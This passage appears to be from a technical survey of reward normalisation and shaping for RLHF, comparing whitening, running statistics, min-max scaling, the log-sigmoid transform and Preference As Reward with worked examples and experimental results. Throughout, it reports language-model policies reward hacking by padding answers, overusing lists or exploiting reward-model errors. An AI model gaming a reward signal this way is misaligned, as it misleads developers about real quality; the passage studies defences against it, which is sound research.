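Every formula in the table subtracts a number $m$ from the reward and divides the result by a positive number $s$. If all responses get the same $m$ and $s$, this preserves their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the four-response example, the padded response D scores 4.5 more than B, the reader's favourite, and B scores 0.5 more than A. The first gap is nine times the second for any $m$ and $s$.

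Without a KL penalty, then, the best policy stays the same. *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026) derives this result for subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and presents it as a guarantee that normalisation does no harm. But if the reward model favours padding, the optimal policy still pads after normalisation.

As noted earlier, a KL penalty makes the scale matter. Dividing the reward by $s$ leaves the penalty at its old size:

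$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{s}\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R] - s\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

The factor $1/s$ in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so the optimum is the same as with raw rewards and $\beta$ multiplied by $s$. For example, $s = 4$ and $\beta = 0.05$ give the same optimum as raw rewards with $\beta = 0.2$. The shift $m$ doesn't change the optimum either, since it adds the same constant to every policy's expected reward.

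In the example, the optimal policy under raw rewards with $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the reference model's odds of D against B by $e^{90}$. Dividing the rewards by 4 reduces this factor to $e^{22.5}$, or about 6 billion. Reducing it to 10 would require $s$ to be about 39. At that scale, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of B against A by only 1.3, so it would learn very little from the reward model correctly scoring B higher. Rescaling, like increasing $\beta$, weakens both the incentive to pad and the incentive to improve.

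Real training runs do not reach these optima. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their PPO policies and the estimated optimum after 2 million samples. Still, the equivalence fits Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT results, where rescaling rewards shortened answers about as much as tripling the KL coefficient did.

One common design normalises the reward after subtracting the KL penalty, as the basic version of REINFORCE++ does. This scales reward and penalty by the same factor, so the balance set by $\beta$ is unchanged. Hu and colleagues report that this version works best when right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. After normalisation, the two schemes differ only in the size of the reward relative to the penalty. Switching to 1 and −1 doubles that relative size, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

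The other design adjusts $\beta$ during training. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some experiments because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds ended at quite different KL divergences. Their controller raises $\beta$ when the divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. It eventually offsets any change in reward scale, but it moves $\beta$ by at most 2% per step, so a fourfold change takes about 70 steps to offset.

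Shifting rewards is harmless only if every response receives the same total shift. PPO code often spreads the reward over tokens, with a KL penalty at each token and the reward model's score at the last one, and some implementations whiten these token rewards directly. The function that Huang and colleagues describe, which comes from the code for Ziegler's paper, can add the mean back after dividing:

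$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The last term is the same for every token, so its total grows with response length. In a batch of 50-token summaries that all score 4.5, ignoring the KL penalty, the mean token reward is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.63. The extra term is then −0.05 per token, which acts as a small length penalty. If the summaries all scored −4.5, it would be a length bonus of the same size. An operation meant only to steady training can therefore reward or punish length, depending on the sign of the average score.

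*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards* scores responses segment by segment. Early segments tended to score below the overall average, so subtracting one global mean gave them strongly negative rewards, and the resulting model was poor. The paper instead normalises each reward using a mean and standard deviation that depend on the segment's position in the response.

### What moving statistics do

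Normalisation mainly helps by keeping updates at a predictable size. If the spread of the rewards doubles during training, the raw advantages double too, as does the gradient for the same responses. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient's size, but they adjust late when the factor keeps changing. A critic is also easier to train if its targets stay near zero while the policy's scores climb.

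Normalising over a batch protects against drift and batches with an unusual mix of prompts, but it doesn't correct for differences in average reward between prompts. Suppose a batch contains the four responses from the example and a second prompt with four similar responses that each score 3 points higher. The batch mean is 3.5, so B's advantage before division is −2.0 on the first prompt and +1.0 on the second. As with any baseline, the average gradient over many samples isn't affected, but the difference between prompts adds noise in any one batch. Subtracting each group's mean first removes this difference, and B gets −0.5 on both prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also lists Mistral's Magistral among the systems that normalise in two steps, within each group and then over the batch.

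During reward hacking, running statistics follow the inflated scores. Suppose that early in training the scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. B, the short answer, has a raw score of 1.5 and gets a normalised reward of 0.25, while D, with a raw score of 6.0, gets 2.5. Later the policy pads most of its answers, and the mean rises to 5.5 while the standard deviation falls to 1. B now gets −4.0, far below average, and D gets 0.5, so the gap between them has doubled from 2.25 to 4.5. The average normalised reward is still close to zero, so a plot of that average alone will not show the change.

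The doubled gap follows from the KL equivalence. With running statistics, the effective penalty coefficient on the raw scale is $\sigma_t\beta$, which changes with the spread of scores. If the policy settles into one padded style and its scores bunch together, the penalty weakens just when it is needed. The spread can also grow, as in the plain PPO runs in *Secrets of RLHF*, where the scores developed a long tail as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Such a tail raises $\sigma_t$, which strengthens the penalty but also shrinks the normalised differences between ordinary answers. Fixed statistics avoid both effects, but they become outdated as the policy changes.

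Min-max scaling is much more sensitive to single scores than whitening. Suppose a batch of 1,024 scores has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 2 and a range from −4 to 8, and one typical score is replaced with a 20. The standard deviation rises to about 2.08, so whitening shrinks the gaps between the other scores by about 4%. The range doubles from 12 to 24, so min-max scaling halves those gaps. If the code keeps the highest and lowest scores from the whole of training, one strange response halves the gaps between all later rewards. That response also receives the highest reward, which reinforces similar responses.

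### Trials on learned reward models

*Secrets of RLHF* tested a mild form of running normalisation, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling sum without subtracting anything. Training curves looked much the same with and without it. The paper's full recipe, PPO-max, stayed stable for 10,000 steps, and people preferred its answers to those of the starting model. But PPO-max combines normalisation with clipping, a KL penalty and several other measures, so neither result can be credited to normalisation. The paper acknowledges that its PPO work aimed at stability more than final performance, and that stability doesn't guarantee better results.

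Huang and colleagues also measured quality. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with and without reward whitening, and asked GPT-3.5 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered the rate at which GPT-3.5 preferred them. At matched lengths, the models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. The per-token length penalty described above may be one cause of the shorter summaries, though the experiment doesn't separate it from a change in the balance with the KL penalty.

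In the same project, centring the scores gave no protection by itself. Each reward model's scores were shifted by a constant so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but two runs with 1-billion-parameter models still drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs earned higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces.

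Hu and colleagues compared batch-wide normalisation with three other critic-free methods. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | Adjustment to the reward | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
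| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch mean and deviation | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group mean and deviation | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | Mean of the other responses | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | Greedy response's reward | 45.1 | 805 |

GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose faster than REINFORCE++'s, and Hu and colleagues conclude that GRPO was hacking the reward model and that batch-wide normalisation avoided it. Their quality scores don't support this, because the two methods tied on Arena-Hard. A large KL divergence shows that the policy has moved a long way, but not that it has got worse. The two methods' answers differed in length by 3%, and ReMax, which doesn't divide by any standard deviation, produced the shortest answers. The methods also differ in the number of responses per prompt and the handling of the KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

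An eight-way comparison of reward transformations, described later, tests mean-and-deviation normalisation and min-max scaling more directly against reward hacking.

### Trials on checkable answers

The cleanest tests of batch-wide normalisation use verifiable rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, changing one technique at a time. Each batch held eight responses to each of 128 prompts. On easy problems, training was unstable when they normalised rewards with the batch mean and standard deviation, but became stable when they subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. On hard problems, the division made little difference.

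The instability arises because the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards shrinks as the policy masters the easy problems. If half the answers in a batch are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If 98% are right, the standard deviation is 0.14 and a wrong answer gets an advantage of −7, so a few failures come to dominate the updates.

Liu and colleagues got the best accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation, the same combination as in the second version of REINFORCE++. But they rewarded correct answers, which leaves little room for padding or formatting to raise the score. A model could still earn an undeserved reward by reaching the right answer to a true-or-false question through faulty reasoning, so they removed many true-or-false questions rather than changing the normalisation.

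Hu and colleagues tested overfitting by training on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. REINFORCE++ solved 40% of the new problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 0.4% for GRPO. In a tool-use task with much more data, the second version of REINFORCE++ averaged 24.1% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for GRPO, though that version also used a different KL penalty.

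Two later studies favour batch-wide statistics. ScaleRL, which used 16,000 GPU-hours, found batch-wide normalisation slightly better than GRPO's group normalisation in both efficiency and final performance. DLER, which limits response length by cutting off long answers, found that accuracy declined under group normalisation, while training with batch-wide normalisation stayed stable. The choice of normalisation in DLER affects whether the model can still learn under the cut-off.

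## Diminishing returns for high scores: the log-sigmoid transform

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a spread leaves the gap between D and B nine times as large as the gap between B and A. Changing that ratio requires a nonlinear transformation that makes an extra point count for less on a high score than on a low one. Clipping does this abruptly, at the bound. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derived a smooth alternative, the log-sigmoid transform, from a definition of what training should achieve.

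### Deriving the transform

Suppose each response to a prompt is either good ($G=1$) or not. The aim is a policy that writes what the reference model would write, on condition that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(G=1 \mid x,y).$$

In principle, one could get this distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and keeping each response with probability $P(G=1 \mid x,y)$. To make the selection stricter or looser, Wang and colleagues raise that probability to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response has to pass two independent judgements to be kept, and with $\beta = 0.02$, fifty.

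The optimal policy under a reward $u$ and a KL penalty is $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{u/\beta}$, as given earlier. This equals the target policy if $e^{u} = P(G=1 \mid x,y)$, so the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

The last step is to get this probability from the reward model. Wang and colleagues call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Write $r$ for the response's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference response's score. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of winning as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and the transformed reward is

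$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The derivation assumes that the reward model's probabilities are accurate. If the reference response scores 1.0, the padded response D, which scores 6.0, has a 99.3% chance of beating it according to the reward model, but the careful reader would disagree. The derivation therefore identifies the right target for an accurate reward model. Whether the transform helps with an inaccurate one depends on the shape of the curve.

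### Why the score has to be centred

Each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset that more preference data would not remove. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant.

The offset is harmless with raw rewards, but with a curved transform it can put one prompt's scores on the flat part of the curve and another's on the steep part. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the transform cancels the offset.

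Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the same offset during reward-model training. They combined several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, which is not meaningful if each model has its own offset. They therefore added a small penalty on $(r^+ + r^-)^2$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, to pull the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

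Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their transform, centring and the log-sigmoid, separately on a helpfulness task. Centring alone gave the same results as raw rewards, as expected mathematically. The log-sigmoid without centring, which amounts to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, did worse than raw rewards.

### Flat at the top, steep at the bottom

The paper illustrates the curve with two responses that have a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10. The transform reduces this factor to $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. A reader would probably notice little difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, the factors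 are about $10^{50}$ without the transform and 1.6 with it.

The slope of the curve is $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which is the chance that the response loses to the reference response. With $r_{\text{ref}} = 1.0$, the slope is 0.82 at C's score, 0.50 at A's, 0.38 at B's and 0.007 at D's. Two padded responses that score 6 and 7 differ by only 0.004 after the transform, so a policy that already pads heavily gains almost nothing by padding more.

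Below the reference, the curve approaches a straight line with a slope of 1. The transformed reward can never exceed 0, but it has no lower limit. The penalty for bad responses therefore keeps growing as their scores fall, but an extremely low score can distort the update. If C scored −20 instead of −0.5, the advantages would be +4.9 for A, +5.1 for B and +5.5 for D, so the update would reinforce padding nearly as strongly as the two better answers.

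### The four responses again

The table gives the transformed rewards for a reference score of 1.0 and the advantages for three reference scores. The advantages are again not divided by the standard deviation.

| Response | Raw reward | Transformed, $r_{\text{ref}}=1$ | Advantage, $r_{\text{ref}}=1$ | Advantage, $r_{\text{ref}}=-2$ | Advantage, $r_{\text{ref}}=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reader's rank 2) | 1.0 | −0.69 | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.83 |
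| B (rank 1) | 1.5 | −0.47 | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.33 |
| C (rank 4) | −0.5 | −1.70 | −0.98 | −0.13 | −2.32 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | 6.0 | −0.01 | +0.71 | +0.07 | +3.49 |

With a reference of 1.0, A and B now have positive advantages, and the update pushes hardest against C, the worst answer. The gap between D and B is about twice the gap between B and A, down from nine times. But D still has the largest advantage, almost three times B's, and as with clipping, no setting can rank D below B.

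The change in the ratio matters when there is a KL penalty. In the earlier calculation with raw rewards, limiting the optimal policy's preference for D over B to a factor of 10 left B's odds against A only 1.3 times better. B's odds against C would be only 2.8 times better. Transformed rewards reach the same limit at $\beta \approx 0.2$, where B's odds improve by a factor of 2.9 against A and about 420 against C. The policy can therefore learn much more from the scores that the reward model got right, for the same amount of padding.

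Weak penalties undo much of this. At $\beta = 0.02$ a response has to win fifty comparisons in a row. D would do so 71% of the time and B about once in 20 billion attempts, so the optimal policy still overwhelmingly favours D. The short, excellent answer that scored 4.0 in the discussion of clipping does far better than B, because it is also on the flat part of the curve. The odds of D against that answer grow by a factor of 8, compared with $e^{100}$ under raw rewards. Like a cap, the transform protects good answers only if they score well above the reference.

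### Setting the reference

The last two columns of the table show the effect of a badly placed reference. With the reference at −2, all four responses are on the flat part of the curve and the advantages shrink to roughly a tenth of their size, so the KL penalty easily outweighs them. Wang and colleagues describe this as saturating too early, while the policy still has much to learn. With the reference at 6, all four are on the steep part or at its edge, B's advantage is negative again, and the result is close to training on raw rewards. The shifts of +3 and −5 from the clipping example would produce the same two columns if the rewards were not centred and the reference were fixed at 1.

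Early saturation has also caused trouble outside language models. In *SHIFT* (2026), a method for training video generators, passing a learned discriminator's scores through an ordinary sigmoid removed almost all the differences between samples, and training effectively stalled. *SHIFT* went back to raw scores and clipped the advantages instead.

For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues recommend setting the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores that the starting model's responses receive on the prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, then trained two small predictors to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. If the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. At the start of training, most responses fall below the reference, where the reward is close to linear, so the transform flattens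 the scores only as the policy improves. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal like "I can't answer that" as the reference.

A percentile reference works best if the starting model rarely exploits the reward model. Suppose the four responses were typical of that model, with one answer in four heavily padded. Their scores have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which puts the estimated 85th percentile at about 4.5, above the score of every short answer. With that reference, B's advantage is −0.10 and D's is +2.7. The padded answers would have raised the reference and removed most of the transform's protection against padding.

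### Experiments with a single reward

The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. That dataset has 44,000 pairs of assistant replies, and a matching harmlessness dataset has 42,000. Wang and colleagues used half of each dataset to train a reward model based on T5-base, a 220-million-parameter network, and the other half for reinforcement learning. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of eight KL penalty strengths for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, once with raw rewards and once with transformed rewards.

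Two judges assessed the results. The first was a much larger T5-XXL reward model trained on the same preference data. It counted a response as a win on helpfulness only if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, and on harmlessness only if it scored above the 95th. The second, a prompted PaLM-2 model, compared each response with a random one from the starting model, with the pair shown in both orders.

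Policies trained on transformed rewards had higher win rates than raw-reward policies at every level of KL divergence, for both tasks and both judges. This is a stronger result than a slower rise in reward would be, because a defence that only holds the policy back would not improve results at a given KL divergence, as with the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The transformed runs also needed weaker penalties to reach the same divergence, with coefficients from about 0.02 to 0.14 for helpfulness, against 0.09 to 0.29 for raw rewards.

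The T5-XXL result deserves less weight than the PaLM-2 one. For helpfulness, its threshold for a win was the same percentile as the training reference. This suits the transform, because the transformed reward gives little credit for exceeding the reference and the test gives none for exceeding the threshold. The concern is partly eased by Wang and colleagues' consistent results at other percentiles. T5-XXL was also trained on the same preferences as the reward model. In a nearly identical set-up, Eisenstein and colleagues found that win rates fell at high KL divergence when PaLM-2 was the judge, but the decline did not show up with T5-XXL, probably because a judge trained on the reward model's preference data shares some of its errors.

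Wang and colleagues also compared policies at similar KL divergences, about 18 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. The transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. The drop in very high scores is largely expected, since the transform removes the incentive to reach them. The drop in very low scores is more informative, because it means training improved responses to prompts the policy had been handling badly instead of raising scores that were already high.

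The log-sigmoid transform substantially reduced two superficial habits. The first was formatting answers as lists. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that training on raw helpfulness rewards raised the share of lists to roughly 50%, although only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists. The second, which Wang and colleagues noticed under harmlessness training, was advising users to consult a professional. They measured it by counting responses that mentioned one of seven words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police". They chose this habit by examining what a policy trained on the raw reward had learned, so the count would miss any different habit that the transformed reward encouraged.

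They did not measure length, and their 256-token limit on responses would have ruled out anything like D. The later comparison by Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used a much weaker KL penalty of 0.005. The transform failed to stop the win rate from falling as the proxy reward rose, and answers grew to 1.7 times the starting model's length.

### What flattening the top discards

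The transform reduces the reward for excellent answers as well as for padding. The short answer that scores 4.0 leads B by 2.5 points in raw reward but by only 0.43 after the transform. This loses more useful information if the reward model is reliable at the top of its range.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the log-sigmoid paper, analysed this mathematically. It treated the proxy reward as a distorted version of the true one and calculated how well the optimal policy would do at each KL divergence. When the order of the best responses was reversed, the win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. When only the top 10% of responses were ranked correctly, the win rate still came close to the best achievable at moderate divergences. These results support flattening the top scores if they are unreliable, because errors there do the most damage,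 but flattening accurate scores weakens the distinctions that matter most. The paper therefore tries to make the scores more accurate, using lists of explicit criteria that a language model writes by comparing pairs of very strong answers.

A related experiment suggests that the steep part of such a curve can matter more than the flat part. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, taking $\log(r+1)$ for scores above 0 and doubling scores below 0. A judge compared the resulting policies with one trained on the plain sum, with ties counted as half a win.

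| Transform of the harmlessness reward | Preferred as more harmless | Preferred as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full transform | 61% | 52% |
| Without flattening above 0 | 57% | 59% |
| Without doubling below 0 | 57% | 27% |

Removing the flattening lowered harmlessness by four points and raised helpfulness by seven. Removing the extra penalty on low scores cut helpfulness by almost half, because the policy began to avoid answering questions. The experiment summed two rewards, and flattening one also gives the other more influence, so the results can't show how much the flattening and the penalty would each contribute with a single reward.

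## Using the probability of beating a reference response as the reward

The log-sigmoid transform takes the logarithm of the reward model's estimated probability that a response would beat a reference response to the same prompt. Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward. They first posted the method, *Preference As Reward* (PAR), in February 2025, and have since added more base models, more training algorithms and a small human check.

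### A predicted win rate as the target

The PAR reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}\big),$$

where $r$ is the score of the policy's response and each $r_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m}$ is the score of a response that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The default is ten reference responses. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the average over many prompts is the win rate that the reward model predicts for the policy against the starting model.

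Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because they wanted the reward to be bounded, and to grow fast early in training and then level off. In the 2025 workshop version, they asked only for an upper bound. The log-sigmoid meets that condition but not the newer one, because it has no lower bound.

The argument for bounding the reward came from two-epoch PPO runs on raw rewards. Lowering a fixed cap on the reward, or raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, raised the win rate and lowered the proxy reward. Low rewards seemed safer to optimise than high ones, which is the reason for preferring a shaped reward that grows quickly at first. A policy that begins as a copy of the starting model has an average centred reward near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

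### The four responses under PAR

With a single reference response that scores 1.0, the four responses from the earlier example get these rewards and advantages:

| Response | Raw reward | PAR reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reader's rank 2) | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.07 |
| B (rank 1) | 1.5 | 0.62 | +0.05 |
| C (rank 4) | −0.5 | 0.18 | −0.39 |
| D (rank 3, padded) | 6.0 | 0.99 | +0.42 |

B's advantage turns positive, but D's is still the largest. The gap between D and B is about three times the gap between B and A, compared with nine times for raw rewards and about twice for the log-sigmoid.

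PAR also flattens low scores, which the log-sigmoid leaves almost unchanged. This limits how much one very low score shifts the other responses' advantages, but it also means that a much worse response gets only a slightly lower reward. If C scored −20 instead of −0.5, its PAR reward would fall only from 0.18 to 0, and the advantages of A, B and D would be −0.03, +0.09 and +0.46. Under the log-sigmoid, the same outlier pushed all three to around +5.

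However, for the same amount of padding, PAR teaches the policy much less about avoiding bad answers such as C than the log-sigmoid does, though more than raw rewards do. Suppose the KL penalty is just strong enough to limit the optimal policy's preference for D over B to a factor of 10. B's odds then improve by a factor of 2.1 against A and 15 against C under PAR, 2.9 and about 420 under the log-sigmoid, and 1.3 and 2.8 under raw rewards.

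A badly placed reference does more damage here than under the log-sigmoid. If the only reference response were padded and scored 6.0, the rewards of A, B and C would all be about 0.01 or lower. Their advantages would be nearly identical, between −0.12 and −0.13, while D's would be +0.37, so the update would teach the policy little except to pad. Averaging over several references makes this less likely, although the number hardly seemed to matter in practice. Fu and colleagues got similar training curves when they varied it from one to ten. A sigmoid without any reference did substantially worse, as Wang and colleagues had found for the log-sigmoid.

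### What the variance theorem explains

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's success to the critic. Returns that vary a lot are hard for the critic to fit, and its mistakes then enter the policy's advantages. Their theorem assumes that the reward at every token lies between −1 and 1, and concludes that

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from token $t$ onwards, and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks a reward slightly for each token of delay. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.999$, which gives a bound of one million. The bound is this loose because it allows for a reward near 1 at every token, while PAR gives its reward only once, at the last token. PAR's final reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, which is a more useful bound. In the four-response example, the variance falls from 5.9 to 0.08.

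Low variance can't be PAR's particular merit, because dividing all rewards by 100 would reduce the variance even further. The training curves show a smaller and steadier critic loss under PAR, but the loss is smaller largely because the rewards are on a smaller scale, and shrinking rewards tenfold shrinks squared errors a hundredfold. Smaller rewards also don't automatically mean smaller policy steps, because the PPO code rescales advantages within each batch before it updates the policy.

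The January 2026 version of the paper has a second theorem, according to which the sigmoid $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives the policy gradient the lowest possible variance. The theorem covers only rewards whose average equals that sigmoid. For example, a reward that is 1 with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and 0 otherwise has the same average, but the random draw adds noise. The raw score, the clipped score and the log-sigmoid fall outside the theorem, so it gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid to any of them.

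### Eight methods on one small model

The main experiment compared PAR with seven other defences and with unshaped PPO. Fu and colleagues used Google's Gemma2-2B as the base model and took prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset they filtered to about 33,000 examples. They trained each policy with PPO for one epoch, using a KL coefficient of 0.005. The reward model, also built on Gemma2-2B, scored the preferred response higher in about 70% of test pairs.

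The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by DeepSeek-V3. Length control adjusts the win rate for the difference in length between the policy's answers and the baseline's.

| Reward used in training | Bounds on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |
| Min-max scaling | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | None | 60.7% |
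| Log-sigmoid | Upper bound only | 47.6% |
| Raw score | None | Near 0 |
| Score clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | Both, but they move | Near 0 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | None | Near 0 |
| ODIN's quality score | None | Near 0 |

The remaining defence, which penalises large scores during reward-model training, also failed, as the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell. The January 2026 abstract reports that PAR leads its competitors by at least five points, but PAR's length-controlled lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points.

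PAR and min-max scaling both keep the reward in a fixed interval. Clipping around a running mean lets the interval move with the mean, and the good results from a fixed cap in the two-epoch runs suggest that the moving cap was the problem. A moving mean may also explain why mean-and-deviation normalisation failed despite keeping the variance near 1. As the mean rises, the same answer receives a lower reward, so the critic has to keep relearning the answer's value. PAR's reference responses come from a frozen model, which gives the critic a steadier target.

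The averaged reward model was an exception, beating most of the transformations even though its scores were unbounded. A better reward model can therefore make up for the lack of a bound.

Fu and colleagues then trained the three best methods for a second epoch. The win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model declined, while PAR's stayed high. They describe PAR as delaying reward hacking, which they accept is unavoidable if training runs long enough. PAR gives developers a longer period in which they can stop training and have a good model. The proxy reward also levels off during that period, so developers can judge when to stop without running outside benchmarks.

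### Scale and discounting as rival explanations

Min-max scaling, which came second, rescales the scores linearly. If it recovers nearly all of PAR's gain, most of that gain must come from something other than PAR's nonlinear transformation of the scores.

Both methods change the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If rewards range over 12 points, as in the earlier example, min-max scaling makes a coefficient of 0.005 act like 0.06 on raw scores. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 makes it act like only 0.01. Under PAR, the equivalent coefficient depends on the response's lead over the reference, and rises from 0.02 when the two are level to 0.11 at a lead of 3 points and 0.75 at a lead of 5. The experimenters had found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw rewards improved the win rate. Giving every method the same nominal coefficient therefore gave PAR and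 min-max scaling a much stronger penalty than most of the other methods.

The log-sigmoid had the opposite problem. It barely changes the gaps between scores well below its reference, so the coefficient there stays near 0.005, about a quarter of the smallest coefficient Wang and colleagues used in their successful helpfulness runs.

Discounting also affects response length. At $\gamma = 0.999$, delaying a reward by 100 tokens reduces its value at the start of the response by 9.5%. PAR and min-max rewards are never negative, so delaying them lowers the policy's return. Discounted to the first token, B's PAR reward of 0.62 after 180 tokens becomes 0.52 and D's 0.99 after 600 tokens becomes 0.54, which almost closes the gap between them.

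Log-sigmoid rewards are never positive, and discounting moves a negative reward closer to zero the later it arrives. Adding 400 tokens of filler to A would raise its discounted reward from −0.61 to −0.41 even if the reward model scored both versions the same. This may partly explain why the log-sigmoid policy's answers grew to 1.7 times the length of the starting model's. Because of discounting, the comparison measured each transformation together with an unintended length bonus or penalty.

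Other choices also made failures more likely. Fu and colleagues tuned the training settings so that the proxy reward would keep growing, which suits a study of reward hacking but is not how a developer would tune a baseline. They also tested each rival method with only one setting. Chen and colleagues' search over clipping bounds showed that the best setting for such a method depends on the rest of the training recipe, so a near-zero score for one configuration is weak evidence against the method in general.

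### Where the curve should flatten

Fu and colleagues tried several other curves, including steeper sigmoids, a polynomial approximation and the hyperbolic tangent. The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$. Centred versions did better than uncentred ones.

The most informative alternative was a shifted sigmoid, $\sigma(3(z-3))$, where $z$ is the response's lead over the reference. It is almost flat at $z = 0$ and steepest at $z = 3$, where the reward model already gives the response a 95% chance of winning. Policies trained on it had lower win rates at first and hacked the reward later in training. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward should rise quickly at first. It also fits the more specific explanation that the shifted curve increases the reward most for score gains in the range where the reward model is least reliable.

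Their calibration check supports that reading. They plotted the reward model's predicted win probability against the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together at first, but the relationship weakened above a predicted probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points. PAR's reward keeps increasing above that point. For a policy that starts at 0.5, two-fifths of the possible gain in reward lies above 0.8, and D's 0.99 is well inside the unreliable range. The latest version of the paper leaves open how quickly the reward should rise and level off.

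### Four models, with and without a critic

The newer experiments used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data, about 43,000 examples, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They covered four base models and three algorithms: PPO, GRPO and *advantage actor-critic* (A2C). A2C trains a critic as PPO does but has no ratio clipping, and Fu and colleagues' version also has no value clipping. Win rates in the table are against the starting model.

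| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Unshaped declines after 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving | Unshaped falls to 0.40; PAR near 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Unshaped falls to 0; PAR stable | Unshaped falls from 0.5 to 0; PAR improves modestly | Both decline slightly near the end |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Unshaped collapses; PAR stays above 0.6 | Both stable | Unshaped ends near 0.52, PAR near 0.62 |
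| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Unshaped ends near 0.84, PAR near 0.81 |

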